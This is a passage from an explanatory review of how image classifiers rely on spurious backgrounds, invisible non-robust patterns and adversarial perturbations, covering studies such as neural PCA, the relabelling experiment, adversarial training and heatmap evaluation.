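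Their method, neural PCA, starts with the 2,048 amounts that the units add to a class's score, listed for every training image of that class. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these lists vary most from image to image. In the hummingbird class, one such direction reflects how strongly a picture shows a bird feeder. The class's score for an image x splits exactly into the amounts that the components add:

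score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variation. For each component, a program altered a plain grey picture to make the component's α as large as possible. The researchers kept the ten components whose generated pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person then marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest α all showed that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly outside the class object.

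Judging a class took about 45 seconds, so one person could go through all of ImageNet in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 230 classes remained. The bird feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the same network, the top five components for "hummingbird" revealed the feeder, but the top five units did not.

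### A bird feeder without a bird

The noise test shows whether a network needs a feature when the object is also in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether the feature alone is enough for the network to predict the class. They searched a collection of 9 million photographs, supplemented by Flickr, for pictures with a high α but no class object. They found feeders without hummingbirds that four networks all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti that all four labelled "freight car", and eucalyptus that all four labelled "koala". Three of these networks had not been used to find the features. Some pictures of bees on a feeder were also labelled "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

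The researchers then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a real picture of the class than for a picture with only the spurious feature. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified in the expected way. The test set therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary picture of a feeder is mistaken for a hummingbird, and it puts those four networks at a disadvantage. It is more useful for comparing other networks with one another.

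Because the score is a sum, it is also possible to remove a spurious component without retraining the network. The correction, called SpuFix, subtracts the component's contribution whenever it is positive:

corrected score(x) = score(x) − max(α(x), 0)

For one picture of a feeder with no bird, the network was 91% confident in "hummingbird", and the feeder component added 4.7 to the score for that class. Subtracting 4.7 divides the odds by e^4.7, or about 110, so the confidence would fall to about 8% if the other scores stayed the same.

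Neuhaus and colleagues correct a different network by finding the direction in its last layer that varies most closely with α across the class's training images, then limiting that direction's contribution in the same way. The table shows the average AUC over the 100 features.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
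| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

The correction worked best on the network where the researchers had found the components. The gains on other networks were much smaller, perhaps because the matched directions capture only part of what those networks use. Some of the accuracy that the first network lost had depended on spurious features. For example, cropping often removes the object itself from the test pictures for "puck" and "balance beam".

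### Patches and the summary token

By the last layer, a network has combined the evidence from the object and the background. Bersch and colleagues examined earlier steps in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 75,000 of their pictures of objects on swapped backgrounds. This network has a list of numbers for each patch of the picture and one extra list that belongs to no patch, the summary token (usually called the CLS token). Each of its 12 blocks passes information between the lists. The classifier then computes the scores from the summary token alone.

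To see what class a patch favours partway through, Bersch and colleagues applied the final classifier to that patch's list, a technique called the logit lens. They compared the patches that favoured the object's class with those that favoured the background's, and sorted the pictures into four groups:

| Group | Final answer | Evidence in the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Correct | Strongly favours the object |
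| Contested win | Correct | Weak or mixed |
| Found but lost | Wrong | Many patches give the object's class |
| No detection | Wrong | Few patches favour the object |

As the object and the background became less alike, clear wins became rarer, and most of the lost accuracy came from cases of no detection. In the last block, the balance among the patches shifted sharply towards the object in correctly classified pictures, but stayed even or leaned towards the background in misclassified ones.

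In the found-but-lost cases, the patches and the summary token both moved towards the object's class until the second-to-last block. In the last block, the patches continued in that direction, but a measure of the summary token's closeness to the object's class fell from about 48% to 23%. The correct class was still among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, usually in second place. When the patches had not detected the object, the correct class was in the top five only 37% of the time.

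Bersch and colleagues used this pattern to test whether the correct answer was recoverable. In found-but-lost cases, the patches that support the second-placed class tend to be more tightly clustered than those that support the top-scoring class. Their rule switches to the second-placed class if the two scores are close, its patches are more tightly clustered, and the two classes are not near neighbours. It corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and made 456 correct answers wrong. Together with about 450 other corrections, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

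The researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new pictures would probably be smaller. But the rule also improved accuracy in four other transformers. One of them averages its patches instead of using a summary token, so the problem is not specific to that token.

The logit lens is limited here because the classifier in ViT-B/16 never uses the patches' lists from after the last block, so any class the lens assigns to them did not affect the answer. Bersch and colleagues treat the rule as a diagnostic test and do not establish what causes these errors.

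### Replacing a cue partway through

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested causes more directly by changing the network's internal numbers. They used two datasets: Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, and UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both are. For each picture, they made a matching version with the misleading cue removed or replaced, and kept the pair only if the change lowered the predicted class's score enough.

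Take a picture of a bird over water. Wang and Lu run the network on this picture and on the matching one without the water. They then run it on the original again, but at one layer they replace the numbers at the water's positions with those from the run without water, and let the remaining layers finish. The effect of the replacement is

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

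Suppose the score is 8 with water and 5 without. If replacing the numbers at an early layer gives a score of 5.3, W is 0.9, and the replacement has removed almost all of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu repeated this at every layer. They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that was still at the cue's positions.

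In 80 to 89% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, locality declined before W did, meaning that the cue's influence spread to other positions while it could still be removed at the source. In 86 to 93% of the pairs, W then fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. Lock-in typically began 57 to 66% of the way through the network. From that point on, numbers at the bird's positions could carry the influence of the water.

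Some lock-in is inevitable in a transformer because the classifier uses only the summary token, so replacing patches must stop working by the end of the network. But it stops working with more than a third of the network remaining, and this early timing is more informative.

Wang and Lu tested whether timing matters by training a small module to reconstruct what the network's activations would have been without the cue. Accuracy in the worst group, such as landbirds over water, was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher when the module acted before lock-in than when it acted after. When another small module chose the layer for each picture, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% for the best fixed layer. The method needs a mask showing where the cue is, so someone has to identify the cue first.

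### What heatmaps can and cannot show

Heatmaps are the most common way to check what a network uses. A saliency map shows how much the class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM weights each feature grid in a later layer by how strongly the score responds to it on average, adds the grids together, and lays the result over the photograph. Neither method tests what happens when part of the picture is removed. In a photograph of a bird on water, a heatmap from a late layer may highlight the bird even when the score depends on the water, if information about the water can move to the bird's positions.

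*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned. One of its checks replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and another trains a network on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed, and several produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could only guess. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a method that still traced a bird's outline after the weights had become random, as a program that only detects edges would.

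Heatmaps are more useful when people know what to look for. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On pictures with the square, the brightest point fell in that corner in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. It still fell there in 56% of saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps when the square was absent. According to the textbook, this suggests that Grad-CAM can reveal the shortcut even without the square, but someone who didn't know about the square might not know how to interpret a highlighted empty corner.

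Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this difficulty by planting a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one chosen class of X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as reliant if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the chosen class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

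They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on the normal model, which ignored it. The heatmaps therefore highlighted the tag almost as strongly when it made no difference to the model's answer. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

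Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible spurious signals. The median fell to 2 only for people who were warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of heatmaps.

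A heatmap can also improve without a matching change in the network's behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added shortcuts such as a coloured patch. Training methods that penalised heat outside the clothing, or matched the heatmap to its outline, increased the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy with the shortcuts randomised by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the clothing alone improved the heatmaps less, but raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. In further tests on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone, networks trained this way also showed the most reliable shift towards using the clothing.

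For ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the correct heatmap is. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a network may use features people don't expect, so an outline of the object can't be treated as the correct heatmap. For transformers, *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that methods described as Grad-CAM compute different quantities, so two similar heatmaps may not measure the same thing.

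A heatmap is a reasonable guide to which region to test, but it doesn't show which property of that region matters. If it highlights an elephant's skin, the classifier might be using the skin's colour, its texture or a pattern that people can't see.

### Why changing a feature is stronger evidence

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use, hence the title *Representation Is Not Reliance*. Ramos and colleagues, for example, could read traces of the camera and the file from an encoder's numbers, but they needed separate tests to find out whether those traces affected predictions. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that test whether a concept can be read from a layer, because these methods also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome.

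Altering the feature avoids this problem because altering a feature that the network ignores should not change its answer. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measures a concept's importance by hiding it. The paper planted a shortcut in a growing share of images, from 0 to 100%, so that the networks relied less and less on real concepts. The measured importance of those concepts fell along with the networks' accuracy on images without a usable shortcut (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets).

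One such test is rarely enough, because removing a feature shows whether the network needs it in that picture, while presenting it alone shows whether it is sufficient. If a hummingbird is in plain view, removing the feeder may change nothing, yet the feeder alone may produce the answer "hummingbird". Conversely, in the earlier example of pale and dark animals, hiding the ground would lower accuracy, although the ground alone doesn't indicate the class. The edit must also leave the rest of the picture intact, which is why Wang and Lu took their replacement numbers from a matching picture instead of using zeros. Researchers can also intervene during training by constraining which internal features a network relies on, as in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

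### Searching with only the outputs

Many commercial classifiers return only probabilities, so outsiders can't inspect their units or patches. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for the features behind a class without using the network's weights or training images. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns a probability for the chosen class. One language model then suggests changes based on whether the probability rose or fell, and another rewrites the description. The program also tests individual words from successful descriptions and keeps the five that produce the highest probabilities.

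A ResNet-50 often classified images of water, waves and marine animals as "snorkel". A vision transformer classified scenes of typing as "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. On Waterbirds, a dataset where the correct finding is known, a variant of the method identified "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

Each picture is a small causal test, but the generator may add things that the description doesn't mention. A picture of the sea might contain a snorkel, so someone has to look at the pictures before attributing the classifier's output to the water. The search is also slow, because each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors and a class may need up to 1,000 steps, or about four hours.

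The method also depends on features that can be described in words. It failed on "howler monkey", a class whose training pictures often show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Carnemolla and colleagues think these are hard to put into words, so changing the description barely changed the probability and gave the search little guidance.

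## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks also use patterns that are too faint for people to notice, or that look like noise when amplified. These patterns can lie across both the object and the background, so they fit neither category. Most of what researchers know about them comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that a program computes to make a network misclassify it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes often work by altering patterns that really do predict the class, whereas many researchers had regarded the resulting errors as flaws in the networks.

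### Degrees of usefulness and robustness

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the class on average, and robust if it still does so under attack. Their full definitions add degrees. A feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, a number above zero, and γ-robustly useful if

average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ

where y is the label (+1 or −1) and δ is any change that the adversary may make to the image x. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this condition even when γ is zero, which means that an adversary can make it point to the wrong class on average.

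Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the adversary may make. Colour values in an image usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often let the adversary change each value by up to 4 or 8 levels, a change that is hard to see. With a limit of 100 levels, even features such as a trunk or a pasture could become non-robust.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether faint patterns can support classification without help from visible ones by building a training set in which every label looks wrong. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Then they took a training image of, say, a cat, picked another class, such as "deer", and computed a small change that made the network classify the picture as a deer, although a person would still see a cat. They labeled the altered picture "deer" and did the same for the rest of the training set. Finally,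 they trained a new network on the altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they picked the new class at random for each picture. In the other, they used a fixed scheme, so every cat, for example, became a "deer". They repeated both versions on a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
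|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. With random labels, a person could learn nothing from the training set, because cats appear equally often under every other label. The computed changes might still add a little visible "deer" content to the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this leakage and found that it could supply a small amount of accuracy.

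Leakage can't explain the result with fixed labels. In that version, the visible features predict the new labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would label real cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so the fixed version is stronger evidence even though its accuracy is lower. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

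The experiment also resolves a problem with the definitions. A feature could be the sum of "has a trunk" and a useless pattern that tiny changes to the image can alter greatly. This feature meets the formal definition of useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the trunk. Ilyas and colleagues point out that networks trained on the altered images could not have learned to classify ordinary photographs from such features.

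*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a commentary on the experiment, raises the possibility that the new network merely copies the old one. If the old network's answers on enough pictures determine its behaviour, a second network could reproduce that behaviour even if the data contained no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the old network's weights. It can copy the old network's features, but these must be useful if the new network classifies ordinary photographs correctly. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even researchers who were sceptical at first went on to replicate and extend the findings.

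Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that contained mainly robust features. They altered randomly chosen images until each one's internal numbers in an attack-resistant network matched those of a target image. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network got 42.2% right when an attacker could change each colour value by 3 levels, but only 2.0% at 8 levels. The attack-resistant network they had started from got 61.6% at 8 levels. They found that the new network had again learned non-robust features, so this procedure doesn't remove them completely.

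### Ten thousand weak features

A single faint pattern hardly helps a classifier, but thousands of them together can predict the label more accurately than an obvious feature such as a tusk. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simple model. One strong feature takes the value +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each vary randomly around a mean that leans very slightly towards the label.

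Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One such feature has the correct sign 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

If an adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of each moves from 0.03 to −0.03, even though the shift is tiny compared with the feature's normal variation. The same shift only lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

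| Classifier uses | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The features that provide the extra accuracy also make the classifier vulnerable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in this model. If the strong feature is correct with probability p, a classifier that misclassifies a fraction e of unmodified examples has an accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p) under attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unmodified examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

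The attack works because it makes one class look like rare examples of the other. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and a classifier with a 1% error rate must get at least 80% of these right by relying on the weak features instead. If the attack shifts the weak features of a cow with a correct strong feature to match a camel's, the cow becomes statistically identical to a camel whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier labels at least 80% of such animals "camel", so it gets at most 20% of the altered cows right. The same applies to altered camels. Animals with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the total, so accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. A classifier reaches this limit only if it misclassifies every attacked animal whose strong feature is wrong.

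More data would not help here, because the limit comes from the distribution. The limit may be less strict for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is not robust.

### The same directions in real networks

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for this overlap in trained networks. They treated an image as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern that one can add to any image at any strength. For each class, they searched for the directions along which its boundary curves most.

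One such pattern for "frog" in CIFAR-10 was a mild diamond striping that looked nothing like a frog. Adding it to a picture of a deer made the classifier label the picture "frog", and it had nearly the same effect on other pictures, whatever they showed. Another pattern, which also looked nothing like a frog, made the classifier label frogs as something else.

Jetley and colleagues then removed everything from the test images except their components along the most curved directions. In many cases, the network needed only a fairly small number of these directions to make most of its usual decisions. The flattest directions were much less useful. Attack programs mainly changed images along the directions that were useful for classification, and they needed much larger changes when the researchers confined them to other directions.

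Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a classifier needs directions that strongly affect a class's score to tell classes apart, and an attacker can exploit any such direction. The more informative finding is that a few fixed patterns that look meaningless to people account for so much of the classifier's accuracy on new images.

Defences that discard fine detail can therefore lower accuracy as well as block attacks. Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before classification. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, while the attack success rate fell from 100% to 41.65%. Making the perturbations ten times stronger raised the success rate to 88.30%, though they were still only about 1.5% as large as the images. An attack designed for the shrunken images also remained as effective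 as before.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss after the worst change that an adversary could make:

minimise over θ: average of max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and δ may change each colour value by no more than a fixed limit. For each batch, the program calculates how changing each colour value would affect the loss, then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss. It pulls any value that has passed the limit back within it and repeats the whole process, often ten times. It then updates the weights, using the altered images with their original labels. With ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

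In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a weak feature with weight w adds 0.03w to the average score in the correct direction during ordinary training, so a larger weight lowers the loss. If an adversary can shift the feature by 0.06, it subtracts 0.03w on average, and a larger weight raises the loss. The strong feature adds 0.90 times its weight without the adversary and 0.84 times its weight with it. Training against the adversary therefore removes the weak features and keeps the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier, the result is 95% accurate with or without the attack, although their proof requires the weak features to have a slightly higher mean of 0.04.

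With few training images, adversarial training can raise accuracy on unaltered images, because the altered images act as extra data. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

Adversarial training selects features by how easily small changes can reverse them, not by whether they belong to the object. In the tests described earlier, it did not make networks less dependent on backgrounds, and it may even stop them from using parts of the object. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they listed how much each unit in the last hidden layer added to that class's score, averaged over attacked test images.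 They then compared the lists for every pair of classes. Similar lists mean that the network uses the same features to recognise both classes.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The lists became more similar until pass 108, when the network was most accurate on attacked test images. By the end, the lists were much less similar and the network was less accurate on those images, although its accuracy on attacked training images had continued to rise.

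Wei and colleagues attribute this to labels that name a single class. Suppose only cars and trucks have wheels, and a network can detect only wheels. Detecting wheels narrows its choice from ten classes to two, which lowers the loss from ln 10 (2.30) to ln 2 (0.69). But wheels can't lower the loss any further, because they also raise the score for "truck" on every picture of a car. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it faster by relying on features that only one class has.

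If the labels are the cause, less absolute labels should help. One method trains the network partly on another network's probabilities, which might give an image of a car some chance of being a truck. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from about 41% to 48%. In their own test, the network's use of shared features hardly declined. But the evidence is mostly correlational. Networks also memorise their training images late in adversarial training, which could lower both the use of shared features and the accuracy.

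### Medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels on five medical datasets, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels after being reduced in size. The program could change each colour value by at most 4 levels, so a specialist would see ordinary scans with the wrong diagnoses.

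On all five, the networks trained on these scans did much better than guessing. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the network reached 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. (These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the individual classes.)

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, to see how well they would do when relying mainly on robust features. They tested the networks on the original images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other damage. The table gives the results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans.

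| Training and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Ordinary training, damaged images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial training, damaged images | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 57.45% | 59.00% |

Networks with ordinary training got almost every attacked image wrong. In these two datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by 10 to 12 points but raised it on damaged ones by 21 and 33 points. The drop doesn't exactly measure how much the faint patterns contribute to accuracy, since adversarial training may also make a network worse at using visible features, as the example of the wheels suggests.

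PneumoniaMNIST, the collection of chest X-rays, was an exception. The network trained only on non-robust features was 81.62% accurate on the original images, where guessing would give 50%, and the adversarially trained network was only slightly better at 83.68%. The non-robust network also did well on damaged X-rays, where adversarial training no longer gave the best results. A pattern that a computed change can easily reverse may therefore survive blur and noise quite well. Random damage pushes thousands of weak features in different directions, so much of its effect can cancel out, whereas an attacker pushes them all the same way.

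Mouton and colleagues did not train their networks to handle the types of damage in the test. Such training might have narrowed the gap. They also note that artificial damage is no substitute for images from another source.

### When faint patterns mislead

Faint patterns can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On 10.00% of the images, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.28%, only the adversarially trained one was. The ordinary network was therefore 5.7 points more accurate overall.

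When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy on the 10.00% fell from 100% to 23.7%. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the 4.28% from zero to 31.8%, which suggests fine detail had been misleading it. However, Zhang and colleagues had selected these images because the network got them wrong, so almost any change could only improve the result. Cropping 2% from the edge moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group and brought in 873 others, so many were probably borderline. Two ordinary networks would also disagree about some images, so the 4.28% probably overestimates how often faint patterns mislead a network.

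Zhang and colleagues also transferred the fine detail from a misclassified picture to one that both networks had classified correctly. The second picture then received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The effect of the misleading detail seems to depend on the particular picture it occurs in, whereas the diamond stripes caused many different pictures to be classified as frogs.

### Perturbations that use no pattern in the data

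The relabelling experiment shows that some perturbations use predictive patterns, but not that all of them do, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that exploit irregularities in one network. The method searches for a change that fools this network but not others trained in the same way. If the change altered a pattern that predicts the class in the data, it should affect the other networks too.

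Crawford and colleagues turned this idea into a test. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities for the original image and for the altered one, measured the distance between the two averages, and divided it by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that turning a cat into a "deer" changed the four networks' answers as much as replacing it with a real deer would. A score near 0 means that the change fooled only the network under attack, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

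The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The percentages for bugs are the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: bugs | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 levels | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
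| 5 levels | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 levels | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 levels | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful changes and almost disappear among larger ones. At 8 levels, a common limit in research, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network also affected the other four. The cut-off of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1 level would be 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues think the two types lie on a continuum.

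They also checked that the score measures something real. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, while images altered to fool only one network went back to their original class 85.7% of the time. When the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment with the images that fooled only one network, the new networks were 11.3% accurate with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. This also counts against the idea that a new network can learn to classify just by copying an old one's answers, since these networks were trained on such answers.

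The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that still work well after small changes to them, reduced the share of bugs at 1 level from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter a data feature stayed at about 3 levels, compared with about 13 after adversarial training.

The test assumes that a pattern comes from the data if several networks respond to it. But networks of the same design, trained on the same images, might respond to it because they share a quirk. Ilyas and colleagues' results with different architectures make shared quirks less likely as a general explanation, but such quirks could still account for some of the high scores.

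### Causes inside the network

Other researchers attribute part of the vulnerability to how networks store and combine features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea of superposition, which is that a network can represent more features than it has units if few are active at once. The features have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. For example, if 200 features each overlap with "antlers" by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises "antlers" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything that looks like an antler.

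This explanation is also compatible with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode mixtures of features that are useful on their own, and that a new network can learn these features from the mixtures. If so, the noise-like pattern in the altered picture need not occur in photographs of deer.

Their evidence comes mainly from small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, a real image network, they had only an indirect measure, which gave results consistent with those from the small networks. They could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether its vulnerability would change.

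The two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of artificial network but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to pack into the 20 units. But the feature sizes Elimadi chose largely determine this outcome. In the setting with the fewest active features, an active strong feature had a value of about 5.7 and an active weak one about 0.19, while the attack could move the input by roughly 0.9. The network also had to reproduce its input rather than classify it, so "non-robust" here doesn't mean "predictive of a class".

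The last step of classification can also contribute to a network's vulnerability to small attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaced the usual weighted sums in a network's last layer with distances to a typical example of each class. Under small attacks on CIFAR-10, the altered network stayed much more accurate, even without adversarial training. But distances also respond less to real differences between classes, so the change makes the network less able to tell classes apart, much as removing weak features does.

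### Whether "class-related" is a fair name

These patterns are predictive, but the evidence doesn't show that they are all class-related. A class-related feature belongs to the thing the label names, and the relabelling experiment doesn't test for that. The program could alter the whole picture, so the patterns the new network learned to associate with cats might come from their fur, the carpet under them, or faint traces of the camera and JPEG compression that also correlate with the class.

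Another way to test a feature is to change it and see whether the correct label changes. This test also counts against calling these patterns class-related, since a picture of a cat with the faint patterns of a deer is still a picture of a cat. But the test alone can't settle the matter, because it would also rule out an elephant's tusks, since an elephant without tusks is still an elephant.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are useful to networks that learn from labels, but much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They conclude that these features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training. A real property of cats might well help a network with any task that involves cats. But very faint detail does little to help a network fill in missing pixels,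 whether or not that detail belongs to the cat.

A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to take in patterns spread across a whole image. In a chest X-ray, a faint pattern that predicts pneumonia could be a real change in the lung that radiologists have never learned to see, or it could come from the portable machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Only the lung change would be class-related, but either pattern could give the same accuracy on that hospital's images. X-rays of healthy and sick patients taken with the same machine would help to show which it is.

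## Natural features that force a prediction

A feature that a network has correctly learned to associate with a class can also cause errors, even if nobody tampered with the training data. If a trunk is strong evidence for "elephant", adding one to a photograph of a cat may outweigh the evidence for "cat". The opposite error is also possible, in which the network relies only on the trunk and its prediction stays the same when the rest of the image changes.

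### The argument from strong features

An attacker who can alter training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the network give a chosen label whenever a trigger pattern appears. Ge and colleagues argue that clean data already contain something similar. They describe each image with one number per class, measuring how strongly the image's features suggest that class. The number for the image's own class is 1, and the others are smaller. A photograph of a cat might have 1 for "cat" and 0.2 for "elephant". A trigger that adds more than 0.8 to the elephant number changes the network's answer to "elephant", and one that adds more than 1 would work on any image.

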